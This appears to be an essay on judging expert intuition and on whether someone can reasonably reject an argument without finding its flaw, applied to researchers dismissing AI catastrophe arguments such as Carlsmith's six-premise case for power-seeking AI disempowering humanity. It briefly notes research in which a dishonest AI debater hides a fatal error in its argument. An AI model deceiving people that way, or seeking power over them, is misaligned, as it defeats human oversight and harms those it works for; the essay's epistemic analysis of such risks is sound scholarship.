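Kahneman and Klein recommend evaluating an expert's judgment by her environment and her history in it, rather than by how sure she is. Other people can check much of this even if she cannot explain her judgment. They can find out how many similar cases she has judged, how soon she learned the outcomes, and whether anyone has shown that such outcomes are predictable.

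When an expert readily says that some questions are beyond her, that deserves some weight, because she has probably had to learn where her skill ends. Klein found that weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to give opinions on matters outside their field, and structural engineers will send a questioner to a colleague who works with different materials. People in these jobs get clear feedback and suffer directly when they are wrong.

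People can learn the wrong lesson even from plentiful feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings where this happens wicked environments. His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and they did fall ill. He had many cases, quick results and an apparently excellent record, but he was giving patients the disease himself because he did not wash his hands between examinations.

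People can make his mistake without hurting anyone. A reviewer who rejects research proposals that seem hopeless to her never sees what they would have produced, so her record can't show which ones she was wrong to reject. Anyone checking an expert's record has to ask which errors could have shown up in it.

### Doctors who feel that something is wrong

Family doctors often report feeling that a patient is seriously ill when the examination gives no clear reason to think so. *Diagnosing Sepsis in Primary Care* cites surveys in which up to 98% of family doctors name intuition as their main way of recognising possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers can check whether such feelings were right because hospitals record who turns out to be ill.

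*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) covered 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Flanders about a new illness. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness. She separately recorded whether she had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if she was unsure why. Twenty-one of the children were later admitted to hospital with serious infections.

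The doctors had a gut feeling about 13 of those 21 children, which gives a sensitivity, or share of real cases detected, of 61.9%. They had no such feeling for 97.2% of the other children, which is the specificity. Serious infection is so rare that a doctor who never felt alarmed would have been right in 99.5% of cases, but like the witness who rejects every line-up, she would not have distinguished the real cases from the rest.

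The two figures combine into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.619 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 22

A gut feeling was thus about 22 times as common among children with a serious infection as among the rest.

The more telling result concerns the 3,369 children whose examination had suggested nothing serious. Six of them did have a serious infection, odds of about 1 to 560. The doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 46 of these children, and two of the 46 were seriously ill. The gut feeling therefore raised the odds to about 1 to 22, a likelihood ratio of 25.5. Two children is very little to go on, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 7.9 to 82. Even so, the study supports taking an unexplained alarm seriously enough to look again, though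 not believing it outright, since 44 of the 46 alarms were false.

The doctors were much more likely to have such a feeling if a parent said that the child's illness was different from earlier ones. Their intuition may therefore have come partly from the parent's knowledge of what was normal for that child.

Later research on children has been less favourable. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children in an emergency department in Riga. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children in England who had a cough and a respiratory infection, and recorded which went into hospital within 30 days. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

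| Study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, all children | 61.9% | 97.2% | 22.4 |
| Urbane and colleagues | 50.0% | 83.6% | 3.1 |
| Turnbull and colleagues | 38% | 80% | 1.9 |

Even the modest figure from England disappeared once Turnbull and colleagues accounted for signs such as wheezing and laboured breathing. The doctors' feelings seemed to reflect things they could have put on a checklist. The feelings still made doctors much more likely to prescribe antibiotics.

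Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a gut feeling. The English doctors reported one for 20% of children and the Belgian doctors for 3%, so the English doctors were probably including any child who seemed quite ill. Turnbull and colleagues also tried the narrower Belgian definition and found no clear link with hospital admission, but they had too few cases to rule one out.

The Riga doctors also recorded the opposite feeling, reassurance that the illness would pass by itself. This is the closest medical parallel to an expert who hears an alarming argument and feels it has no merit. Of all the children in the study, 28% had a serious bacterial infection, compared with only two of the 46 (about 4%) about whom the doctors felt reassured. An unexplained feeling that all is well can evidently be informative, at least for doctors in a department that sees about 9,000 feverish children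 a year.

The results for cancer are more encouraging. In *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020) combined four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high when the family doctor had recorded a gut feeling. In one Dutch study they reviewed, 43% of the patients referred on a gut feeling by doctors with more than 15 years' experience had cancer, compared with 26% of those referred by less experienced doctors. Experience made no such difference to the Belgian doctors' feelings about infections. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that the quality of feedback matters as well as the quantity. A family doctor will usually hear that a patient had cancer, but may never learn what infection a child had if the child recovers at home.

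### Skilled at one task, unskilled at the next

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are good at some parts of their work and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be expert at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

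Skill at one judgment may not carry over fully even to a closely related one. *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* reports that emergency doctors' overall impressions identified bacterial infections more accurately than standard blood tests did. Their impressions of whether a patient would die had only limited value. If skill does not carry over fully between two questions about the same patient, there is little reason to expect it to carry over from understanding a technology to predicting its effects on the world. A motor engineer in 1900 might have been able to recognize a worn bearing by its sound, but his work had taught him nothing about suburbs or traffic deaths. This applies equally to engineers who foresee disaster and those who don't.

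Kahneman thinks fractionated expertise helps to explain the illusion of validity. A financial analyst or a psychotherapist gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and deservedly becomes confident about them. She may become just as confident about her long-term judgments, where feedback is late, scarce and ambiguous and so does little to correct her. Neither she nor the people listening to her can easily tell where her skill stops.

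Skill can also fail because the world changes. The University of Oxford's *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored* notes that vaccination has made serious childhood infections rarer, so doctors now have less experience of them. Rarity also makes a doctor's gut feeling that a child is seriously ill less likely to be right, even if the doctor's skill is intact. If serious infections became ten times rarer among the Flemish children who seemed well, and the likelihood ratio stayed the same, the gut feeling would be right about once in 220 times instead of about once in 23.

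A situation that looks familiar but works differently is more dangerous. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its structural supports. A commander's sense of how long a building will stand comes from the buildings he has known. If none of them had this damage, he could rely on the usual signs of safety and keep his crew inside too long.

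Experts have some protection against this. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice that a case is unusual as a mark of expertise, and good physicians who sense that a patient fits no familiar category start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. But a commander can recognize that a fire is unlike any he has fought without knowing what it will do next.

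## Can a person know that an argument fails without finding where?

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question when writing about scepticism, the view that people know far less than they think. A sceptic might argue that you do not know you have hands because you cannot rule out that you are dreaming. Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, but people who reject it disagree about which step is wrong. If they can still reasonably reject the argument, perhaps an expert can reasonably reject an AI risk argument without finding its flaw.

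### Moore's comparison

In his 1939 lecture *Proof of an External World*, the English philosopher G. E. Moore (1962) held up one hand and then the other and concluded that external things exist. He called this a rigorous proof because it met three conditions: the premise differed from the conclusion, he knew the premise was true, and the conclusion followed from it. A sceptic will deny that he knew the premise.

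Moore's answer to Bertrand Russell is more useful here. Russell had argued that Moore did not know for certain that the thing in his hand was a pencil. Moore counted four assumptions behind this argument and said he was more certain that he knew it was a pencil than that any one of the four was true. He had a suspicion about which one was false, but his answer did not depend on it.

His comparison rests on the fact that the premises of a valid argument, taken together, cannot be more probable than its conclusion:

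P(all premises true) ≤ P(conclusion true)

Suppose Moore is 99% sure that Russell's conclusion is false. He can then give the four assumptions at most a 1% chance of all being true. The chances he gives each assumption of being false must add up to at least 99%, so at least one of those chances must be about 25% or more. If he has no idea which assumption is at fault, he can spread the doubt evenly.

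The same reasoning applies to a sceptical AI researcher. If she is 99% sure that the catastrophe Carlsmith describes will not happen, she has to give at least one of his six premises a chance of about 46% or less, assuming the earlier ones hold, because 0.46⁶ is about 0.01. If she considers the premises one by one and thinks each is very likely, her opinions are inconsistent, and she has to change her mind about either a premise or the conclusion.

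She cannot use Moore's comparison to decide which to change. A man who is certain that the Earth is flat can also say he is surer of this than of the premises of any argument against it. Moore was right, unlike this man, and the difference lies in how well each supports his starting point.

### Two explanations for finding no flaw

Thomas Kelly, in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, a French translation of a 2005 paper, asks why it is not dogmatic to refuse to accept an argument in which one can find no flaw. He suggests that a reader in this position should ask what best explains her failure to find one. She should accept the conclusion if the best explanation is that the argument has no flaw, but keep her existing view if it is that the argument has a flaw she is not well enough informed or sharp enough to see.

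Kelly points out that this dogmatism is unusually modest, because the person refuses to change her mind out of a low opinion of her own abilities. The sceptic, by contrast, insists that an argument that appears flawless probably is, although he does not trust appearances anywhere else.

Kelly sympathises with Moore. He suspects that it could never be reasonable to be persuaded by a sceptic's argument, and that we can know this before we hear the details. He admits that it is hard to say why, and rejects several of the usual explanations. But Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails, and *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues against the idea that common-sense claims are more plausible than philosophical ones. Many philosophers still side with Moore. In *Common Sense as Evidence*, Kelly quotes the philosopher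 Kit Fine's description of the present as an "age of post-Moorean modesty", in which many doubt that philosophy can undermine what people ordinarily believe.

Kelly's question is useful to ask about an expert who names no flaw, because the answer varies from case to case. If an engineer cannot find a flaw in a premise about how rival governments will behave, her own limits are a very good explanation. They are a much worse explanation if the premise is about a subject she has worked on for years.

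### Fantl's argument

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Jeremy Fantl extends this reasoning from scepticism to controversial questions in science, religion, ethics and politics. He argues that a person can sometimes know that an argument's conclusion is false even when she cannot find the flaw in the argument.

One of Fantl's examples is a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer has no idea how they got there, and a jury might well acquit him, but he still knows that he did it. That case is easy because the murderer has evidence that the jury lacks. Fantl is more interested in arguments that would still convince many people even if they had all of one's own evidence.

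He calls an argument apparently flawless for a person if she has studied it, finds each step compelling and has at most a vague hunch about where it goes wrong. Noticing that a familiar proof that 1 = 0 divides by zero counts as finding the flaw, because it explains why the proof fails, but knowing only that the conclusion is false does not. A step can feel compelling even to someone who doubts it, just as two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal.

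His argument then runs as follows:

1. **Good-looking arguments are easy to come by.** Suppose a person knows some controversial claim in a field she has no training in. Clever people who deny it want to produce convincing arguments, and many of these will use methods she cannot judge. So there could easily be an argument against her that she would find apparently flawless. Fantl calls this the Principle of Modesty.
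2. **This alone does not destroy knowledge.** If it did, anyone who could not answer Zeno would not know that things move.
3. **Meeting such an argument is therefore weak evidence.** She should already have suspected that one was out there. Apparently flawless arguments often exist on both sides of a controversy, and at most one side is right, so many of them have false conclusions.
4. **Strong support can outweigh weak evidence.** If her reasons were good enough for knowledge when such an argument could easily exist, they will sometimes still be good enough when it turns up.

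Fantl uses a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* for the third step. Sam looks into a magic mirror, sees destruction in his home country and wants to turn back. Galadriel reminds him that he had already decided to go on, knowing that evil things might well be happening there. If he allowed for that danger when he decided, seeing it should not change his decision.

Fantl concludes only that a person *sometimes* keeps her knowledge. He grants that someone whose support for a claim was barely enough for knowledge might lose that knowledge if the new argument weakened her support even slightly. His third step also depends on her having good evidence for her own view already. If half the apparently flawless arguments in a controversy have true conclusions, meeting one is not in itself a reason to think that it is misleading.

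### Tom and the library book

A well-known puzzle, which Gilbert Harman published in 1973 and credited to Saul Kripke, suggests that Fantl's conclusion would license ignoring all contrary evidence. Suppose a librarian knows that Tom stole a book. Any evidence that he did not must then be misleading, since it points to something false. It seems senseless to be swayed by evidence you know is misleading. So the librarian may ignore everything that ever turns up in Tom's favour, which is absurd.

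Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Today the librarian knows that any evidence for Tom's innocence would be misleading. If a reliable witness says tomorrow that Tom was abroad that week, she may no longer know that he stole the book. In that case she also no longer knows that the witness's testimony is misleading, and she has no excuse for ignoring it.

Fantl accepts this answer when the evidence comes as a surprise, as the witness did. But someone with a view on a controversial question should expect arguments against it from the start, so he thinks meeting one often leaves her knowledge intact. He illustrates the difference with a patient whose surgeon has told her she broke a bone in her wrist. In the office of her employer's doctor, she sees her X-ray with a note that no fracture is visible. She can no longer claim to know the bone is broken. But if she had been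 sure all along that this doctor would produce evidence against a fracture, the note should hardly affect her confidence.

This makes a lot depend on what a person expected, and other people can manipulate those expectations. A cult leader can warn his followers that outsiders will bring clever arguments, so that the followers aren't surprised when they hear them.

### Arguments one has not read

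An expert may also reject arguments she has never looked at. Fantl recounts that Nathan Ballantyne raised this as the problem of unpossessed evidence in 2015. You might have worked out a careful view on government spending and economic growth fifteen years ago, then had a family and a busy job. One evening you search for recent research and get thousands of results. Your old reasons still seem right to you, but some of the new work evidently challenges them, and you have read none of it.

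Ballantyne thinks that in many such cases, keeping the old view is no longer rational. He allows exceptions, such as when you know that a cigarette company paid for the research on smoking that you haven't read, or when your own evidence settles the matter beyond doubt. But he thinks people rarely have evidence that good on controversial questions.

Fantl is more optimistic. Most people who know that the Holocaust happened, or that vaccines do not cause autism, have never read the writers who argue otherwise. He is clearly right about these examples, but in both of them the relevant experts agree, and a layperson has usually heard that they do. There is no such agreement in the economics example.

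A researcher who considered and rejected the arguments about AI risk ten years ago, and hasn't followed the subject since, is more like the former economics student. She may have had excellent reasons at the time, but she knows that people have since tried to answer them, and she doesn't know how well they did.

### Why an amateur can be safer than an expert

Fantl claims that ignorance of a subject can help someone keep her knowledge when she cannot fault an argument against it. An amateur would probably miss a flaw in a technical argument, so her failure to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is good. An expert usually finds the flaws in bad arguments in her own field, so her failure is stronger evidence. Similarly, a thousand heads in a row are much stronger evidence that a coin is biased than a single toss of heads.

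Fantl's main example is telepathy. In eleven experiments that the psychologists Daryl Bem and Charles Honorton analysed in 1994, one person concentrated on a picture while another, isolated from the first, tried to pick it out of four. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but people picked the right picture in more than 32% of 329 trials. Critics of later analyses objected that they combined experiments too different to pool, and the analysts replied that they had followed standard practice. Most people cannot judge who is right. Fantl thinks that someone who already knows there is no telepathy can keep that knowledge without settling the dispute, because she never expected to be able to find a mistake in such statistics. A statistician who checked the analysis and found no mistake would have more reason to reconsider.

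Fantl adds two qualifications that keep this from being a general argument for ignorance. Experts find far fewer bad arguments convincing than amateurs do, so they rarely end up in the statistician's position. And before reading a new argument, an expert can be at least as confident as an amateur that it contains a mistake. She loses her advantage only if she looks for the mistake and finds none.

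The amateur also needs another basis for her view, one she is competent to judge. Fantl proposes testing whether that kind of evidence could give her knowledge by itself. A layperson cannot evaluate climate models, but she can recognise that climate scientists agree, which is enough for her to know that the climate is warming. When a maverick shows her a model whose results contradict this, she has good reason to distrust her judgment of the model but no similar reason to distrust her judgment that the scientists agree.

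Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees with Fantl that people can dismiss arguments they cannot fault, but disagrees about why. If industry-funded scientists write a persuasive article denying that smoking causes cancer, a reader can dismiss it because she knows what most experts think and who paid for the article. Ballantyne doesn't see how being an amateur helps. Fantl holds that a claim's feeling obvious can sometimes give a person knowledge, but Ballantyne replies that such a feeling is reliable only if exposure to enough of the relevant facts has trained it. An amateur's feelings about a technical subject lack that training, so if she is right, it is by luck.

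Ballantyne also imagines an amateur who realises that if she had worked harder and become an expert, she would have had to change her mind at least a little in response to this argument. She has kept her confidence only because, in his words, "I was slacking off".

Fantl has replied that the amateur can just as well think that the argument naturally looks worrying to her, since she does not really understand it, and that an expert could presumably say where it goes wrong. Which of these thoughts is right depends on whether she still knows that the conclusion is false. He adds that people often know things outside their expertise, for example that chlorophyll makes plants green. He also concedes that she might lose her knowledge if she learned that an expert had failed to find a flaw.

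That concession matters for AI. Ballantyne's explanation seems right for smoking, where an amateur who didn't know what experts think would be in a weak position. With AI risk, experts disagree, so an amateur has no consensus to rely on. She can still hope that some expert could find a flaw in the argument. But if she asks a sceptical researcher and gets only "it's wrong", she has learned that at least one expert could not or would not explain the mistake. If the researcher tried hard and failed, she has more reason to worry than before she asked.

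### What expertise costs

Expertise can therefore make the feeling that an argument is wrong more trustworthy, if practice has trained that feeling, but it also makes a failure to find the flaw harder to excuse. A researcher who says "I have trained these systems for twenty years" gives a reason to trust her hunch, but also a reason to expect that she could find the flaw if there were one.

An expert's inability to name a flaw counts against her judgment more in some kinds of expertise than in others. A mathematician's job is largely to find mistaken steps in proofs, so her failure to find one is a reason to doubt her rejection. The neonatal nurses were experts at noticing sick babies, so it is unsurprising that they could not at first explain how they did it. AI researchers do some of both. They look for mistakes in one another's papers, but much of their daily skill is in getting systems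 to work, which gives them little practice at analyzing a long argument about the future.

How much failing to find a flaw counts against rejecting the argument also depends on the premise. If an engineer can't find a flaw in Carlsmith's premise about humanity losing power, she can say, following Fantl, that she lacks the expertise to find one. She can't say that about the premise on how hard safe systems are to build, which is also where her hunch deserves the most trust.

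Fantl thinks writers have a good reason to set out the objections to their own arguments at length, because doing so makes the reader less of a novice. If she has learned the best objections and why the writer thinks they fail, but still cannot find a flaw, her failure counts for more in the argument's favor. People who want experts to take AI risk arguments seriously could do this for the parts that lie outside each expert's field.

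### Distrusting people who argue well

Some people have a more general reason to resist arguments they cannot answer. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes it in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay that he reposted in 2019. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too. The replies to the rebuttals also convinced him, and this continued for several more rounds.

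Alexander then read other cranks. Several of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of what had convinced him had to be false. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to you as true ones, you can't judge whether an argument is true by how convincing it sounds. When Alexander hears a new theory of the Bronze Age now, he agrees that it makes sense but refuses to change his mind.

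The philosopher Hilary Kornblith defended a related kind of distrust in *Distrusting Reason* (1999). People who are good at arguing are often also good at rationalising, or finding respectable reasons for what they already wanted to believe. Where this is common, skill in argument is a poor guide to who is right. Someone may then reasonably give little weight to a clever argument because of her experience with clever people.

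Alexander distrusts his own judgment, and he had tested it. An AI researcher could try the same kind of test by reading the best case that advanced AI will probably be disastrous and the best case that it will almost certainly be safe. If she finds each convincing while she is reading it, she has learned that feeling convinced is not a very reliable guide on this subject. She should give little weight to her impression of either case, including the one she agrees with.

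Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* recommends that most people refuse to be argued into beliefs that sound weird. One objection is that this policy would protect any false belief. Alexander notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the belief that sounds weird, so an astrologer who followed the policy there could never learn that he was wrong. Alexander accepts part of this objection. He uses the policy mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he is glad that some people never adopt it, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is mistaken.

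Fantl's answer is stricter because it applies only to people who already know that a conclusion is false, and believing that it is false isn't enough. To know something, a person must have a true belief and good support for it. The astrologer has neither. The cult leader's followers don't either, however well he has prepared them for clever visitors.

That answer is correct, but the astrologer also thinks he knows, so he will feel entitled to the same protection. Fantl admits that his principle is not complete advice and compares it to the rule that you can safely serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy. The rule is true, but a cook who is wrong about what is in the dish can still kill someone while trying to follow it.

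Someone may know that your argument's conclusion is false even if she has not answered the argument. Fantl concludes that to criticize her for rejecting it, you have to show that she does not know this. So when an expert rejects an AI risk argument without naming a flaw, it is better to ask how she knows the conclusion is false than which premise is wrong.

### Could anyone already know that AI will not cause a catastrophe?

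People know that things move because they see it all the time. They can also know some things about the future, such as that next January in Norway will be colder than next July, because they have a long record of similar years. They have no such record for machines that outdo the best human experts at science, strategy and persuasion.

Carlsmith's argument also differs from Zeno's in that most of its premises are claims about technology, companies and governments, which evidence can support or weaken. Kelly discusses beliefs that philosophical argument cannot undermine, but he leaves open that particular experiences or scientific discoveries might undermine them. Accepting everything Moore said about hands and pencils therefore doesn't give someone a general justification for dismissing arguments like Carlsmith's.

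A sceptical researcher might answer that she has never seen good evidence of the danger. This can be a good reason for doubt, but Fantl says that knowledge resting only on an absence of evidence does not entitle someone to reject an argument without finding its flaw. We know there is no mammal with 37 legs because nobody has seen one, and anyone who saw one would immediately lose that knowledge. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is safe only because nobody has shown her a good reason to worry cannot use that belief to dismiss a good reason when she is given one.

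She might say instead that people have always predicted disaster from new technology and have generally been wrong. Fantl calls this reasoning the "here-we-go-again" induction, and he mentions fear of new technology as something that could make bad arguments tempting. He would like some version of the induction to work, but worries that it proves too much. Many scientific theories that once looked flawless also turned out to be false, and that is a poor reason to ignore today's science. Past false alarms do justify starting with a low estimate of the danger, but that is not knowledge, just as someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know before the draw that it will lose.

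Her last remaining reason for rejecting the argument is that the idea strikes her as absurd. Fantl thinks such a feeling can amount to knowledge when it is based on a vast amount of experience. He gives the example of telepathy, which would conflict with nearly everything people have observed about how information travels. The feeling that machines cannot take control of the world is also based on experience, but with machines that were less capable than people at most of the tasks that would matter. Ballantyne's point about untrained feelings applies to experts here too.

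She may well know narrower things, such as that the spam filter she maintains will not seize power, or that a proposed method will not work on the systems she builds. She can dismiss a clever argument against one of these claims without finding the mistake. If something she knows contradicts one of Carlsmith's premises, she also has good grounds for rejecting his argument, and she can say which premise she rejects.

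The same limits apply to a researcher who is sure that AI will cause a catastrophe. She does not know this the way she knows that things move, so she cannot dismiss a reassuring argument merely because she thinks its conclusion is false.

A sceptical expert who cannot find a flaw in the argument can still think a catastrophe very unlikely, and her own limits may be the best explanation of her failure to find one. But she cannot treat this failure as irrelevant on the grounds that she already knows the answer. How much it should change her mind depends on how likely she was to find a flaw if there was one.

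## How strongly does failure to find the flaw support the argument?

How strongly a failed search for a flaw supports an argument depends on the detection rate, which is the probability that a given person, after a given search, finds the flaw in an argument that has one. Similarly, someone who glances round a kitchen and sees no keys has learned little about whether they are there, but if she empties every drawer and still finds none, they are probably somewhere else.

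Suppose a reader studies 100 arguments for startling conclusions, of which one is sound and 99 are flawed. If she can find the flaw in 95% of flawed arguments, she will find it in about 94 of the 99. That leaves about six arguments she cannot fault, the sound one and five others, so each has about a one in six chance of being the sound one.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. A sound argument always survives her search, while a flawed one survives with a probability of 1 minus the detection rate. So after a failed search:

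odds that the argument is sound = earlier odds ÷ (1 − detection rate)

A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Starting from there, the rule gives:

| Detection rate | Flawed arguments that survive, out of 99 | Probability that a surviving argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (she did not look) | 99 | 1% |
| 50% | about 50 | 2% |
| 95% | about 5 | 17% |
| 99% | about 1 | 50% |

A reader who would have found the flaw half the time should hardly change her mind when she finds nothing. When the detection rate is high, small differences in it matter a great deal. If a reader initially gives the argument a 1% chance of being sound, and thinks she catches 99% of flaws but really catches 90%, then after finding none she will raise that chance to 50% when she should raise it to only 9%.

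The rule assumes that she never objects to a sound argument, but ingenious people sometimes do. Suppose she would wrongly object to half of all sound arguments. With a detection rate of 95%, her failure to object then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 10 instead of 20. If she objects to sound and flawed arguments equally often, the result of her search is not evidence either way.

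The rule also gives only the probability that the argument is sound, and the probability that its conclusion is true may be higher.

### What sets the detection rate?

The first hours of study add the most to the chance of finding a flaw. If each hour gave an independent 20% chance of spotting it, five hours would give a detection rate of 67% and ten hours 89%. In real searches the gains shrink faster, because people find the easy flaws first. A researcher who hears an AI risk argument for the first time from a journalist has had perhaps a minute to think, so her failure to answer is almost no evidence for the argument.

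Her field also affects how strongly her failure to find a flaw supports the argument, and where any flaw is likely to be. Suppose an engineer would catch 90% of flaws in the technical part of an argument and 20% of those in the part about politics, and that a flaw is equally likely to be in either. She would catch 55% of flaws overall, so finding none roughly doubles the odds that the argument is sound. If there is a flaw, there is now an 89% chance that it is in the part about politics. She has good reason to say "if this is wrong, it's probably wrong somewhere I can't judge", which is more informative than "it's wrong".

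A longer argument has more places for a mistake, and readers can give each one less attention. The hardest mistake to find may be in a premise that the writer never states. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book and two equally important implicit ones that the book barely argues for. A reader who checked only the explicit premises, even perfectly, could still miss a flaw in the implicit ones.

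The least obvious influence on how strongly an expert's failure to find a flaw supports an argument is how the argument reached her. Suppose there are 1,010 arguments, of which 10 are sound. In 900 of the flawed ones, any careful reader would find the mistake. In the other 100, a careful reader has a 50% chance of finding it. She would find the mistake in 95% of all the flawed arguments, but she never sees the 900 obviously flawed ones, because other people have already found their mistakes and stopped passing them on. She sees only the 10 sound arguments and the 100 subtly flawed ones. Each therefore has a 9% chance of being sound before she reads it, and her failure to find a flaw raises this only to 17%.

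If she started from 9% and also credited herself with a 95% detection rate, she would arrive at 67%. That would count the easy flaws twice, because the 9% already accounts for other readers finding them.

Authors can also select for persuasiveness on purpose, by testing an argument on readers and rewriting whatever they object to. The resulting argument may be better, or the author may just have hidden its flaw more effectively. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports the same difficulty in research on debate between AI systems, where a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate.

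### When there is no single flaw to find

So far I have assumed that a good enough search would find the flaw in any bad argument. That assumption fails when the doubt is spread over many premises.

If an argument has twenty independent premises, each with a 95% chance of being true, the probability that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A reader who goes through them one at a time will find none she disbelieves. Even if she learned that at least one was false, her doubt about any particular premise would rise only from 5% to about 8%. Similarly, an author can believe each sentence in her book and still apologise in the preface for the errors that must remain.

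Carlsmith's argument has only six premises, but he is much less sure of them. In his 2021 report, he gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and warned readers to hold the numbers very lightly. The table compares his numbers with those of an invented doubter. It also includes estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, whom the company Good Judgment recruited to review his report. Carlsmith describes their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

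| Premise | Carlsmith | Invented doubter | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 30% | 58% |
| 4. Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 50% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 5% |
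| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | about 1.2% | 1% |

The doubter is never more than 20 percentage points below Carlsmith, but her total is about a quarter of his. If someone asks her which premise is wrong, she has no good answer, because she disagrees a little with all of them. She could fairly reply that Carlsmith himself thinks premises 3 and 5 are more likely to be false than true. (AI has advanced so much since 2021 that a doubter today would probably give premise 1 far more than 50%. At 95%, her total would be 2.3%.)

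The superforecasters reached almost the same total in a different way. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three, especially premise 5. So they could say where they thought the argument went wrong.

This difference affects what could change their minds. Fully convincing the invented doubter of premise 5 would raise her total from 1.2% to 4%, and convincing her of any other single premise would raise it no higher. The superforecasters' six numbers multiply to about 0.2%, and fully convincing them of premise 5 would raise that twentyfold, to about 4%. Someone who wants to persuade an expert therefore has reason to ask for a rough probability for each of the six premises before choosing which one to argue about.

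Even people who can give the numbers may not be able to defend them. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' written reviews, and their arguments did not change his view much. He suspects that successful forecasters may get most of their advantage from how much weight they give each consideration, which is harder to argue about than whether a consideration matters. If he is right, someone could read every reason a good forecaster gives and still not learn most of what makes her forecasts accurate.

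In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own total from about 5% to over 10%, in a note where he did not say which premises had changed. He had also written in his original report that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and what was on his mind, and that low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. The doubter's 1.2% is within that range, so although she does disagree with him, the disagreement is no larger than his uncertainty about his own view.

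A reader can explain why an argument did not convince them without calling any of its premises false. A reviewer in Lawfare, for example, calls the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

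### The multiple-stage fallacy

A strong reply to the doubter is based on what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists the stages needed for some outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. With enough stages, this method can make almost any outcome look improbable, including outcomes that then happen.

*Multiple stage fallacy* describes how the statistician Nate Silver, in August 2015, listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%, and he won the nomination. The original 2% might have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people. The clearer mistake was to assume that, after passing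 four stages, he would still have only an even chance at each of the others.

Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky puts this mistake "first and foremost". Each probability has to assume that the earlier stages happened, and people find it hard to imagine how much they would have changed their minds by then. The error can be large when the premises share a cause. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is hard to control and institutions cope badly with it. In that case, each of six premises is independently 90% likely, and otherwise each is 40% likely. Each premise then has a 45% chance overall, and 0.45⁶ is about 0.8%. But the premises tend to be true together, so the correct probability that all six are true is about 5.7%, about seven times as high. If the first five turned out to be true, AI would probably be hard to control and institutions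 would probably be coping badly, so the sixth would have an 83% chance.

Another mistake is to forget that the same outcome may come about in other ways. Carlsmith accepts that his premises give only a lower bound on its probability. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not quite fit his premises.

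People also avoid extreme probabilities. Someone reluctant to go above 80% for any claim will give the conclusion of a ten-stage argument at most an 11% chance, however strong the stages are. Carlsmith tried to check for this by restating his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%, but he admits that the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

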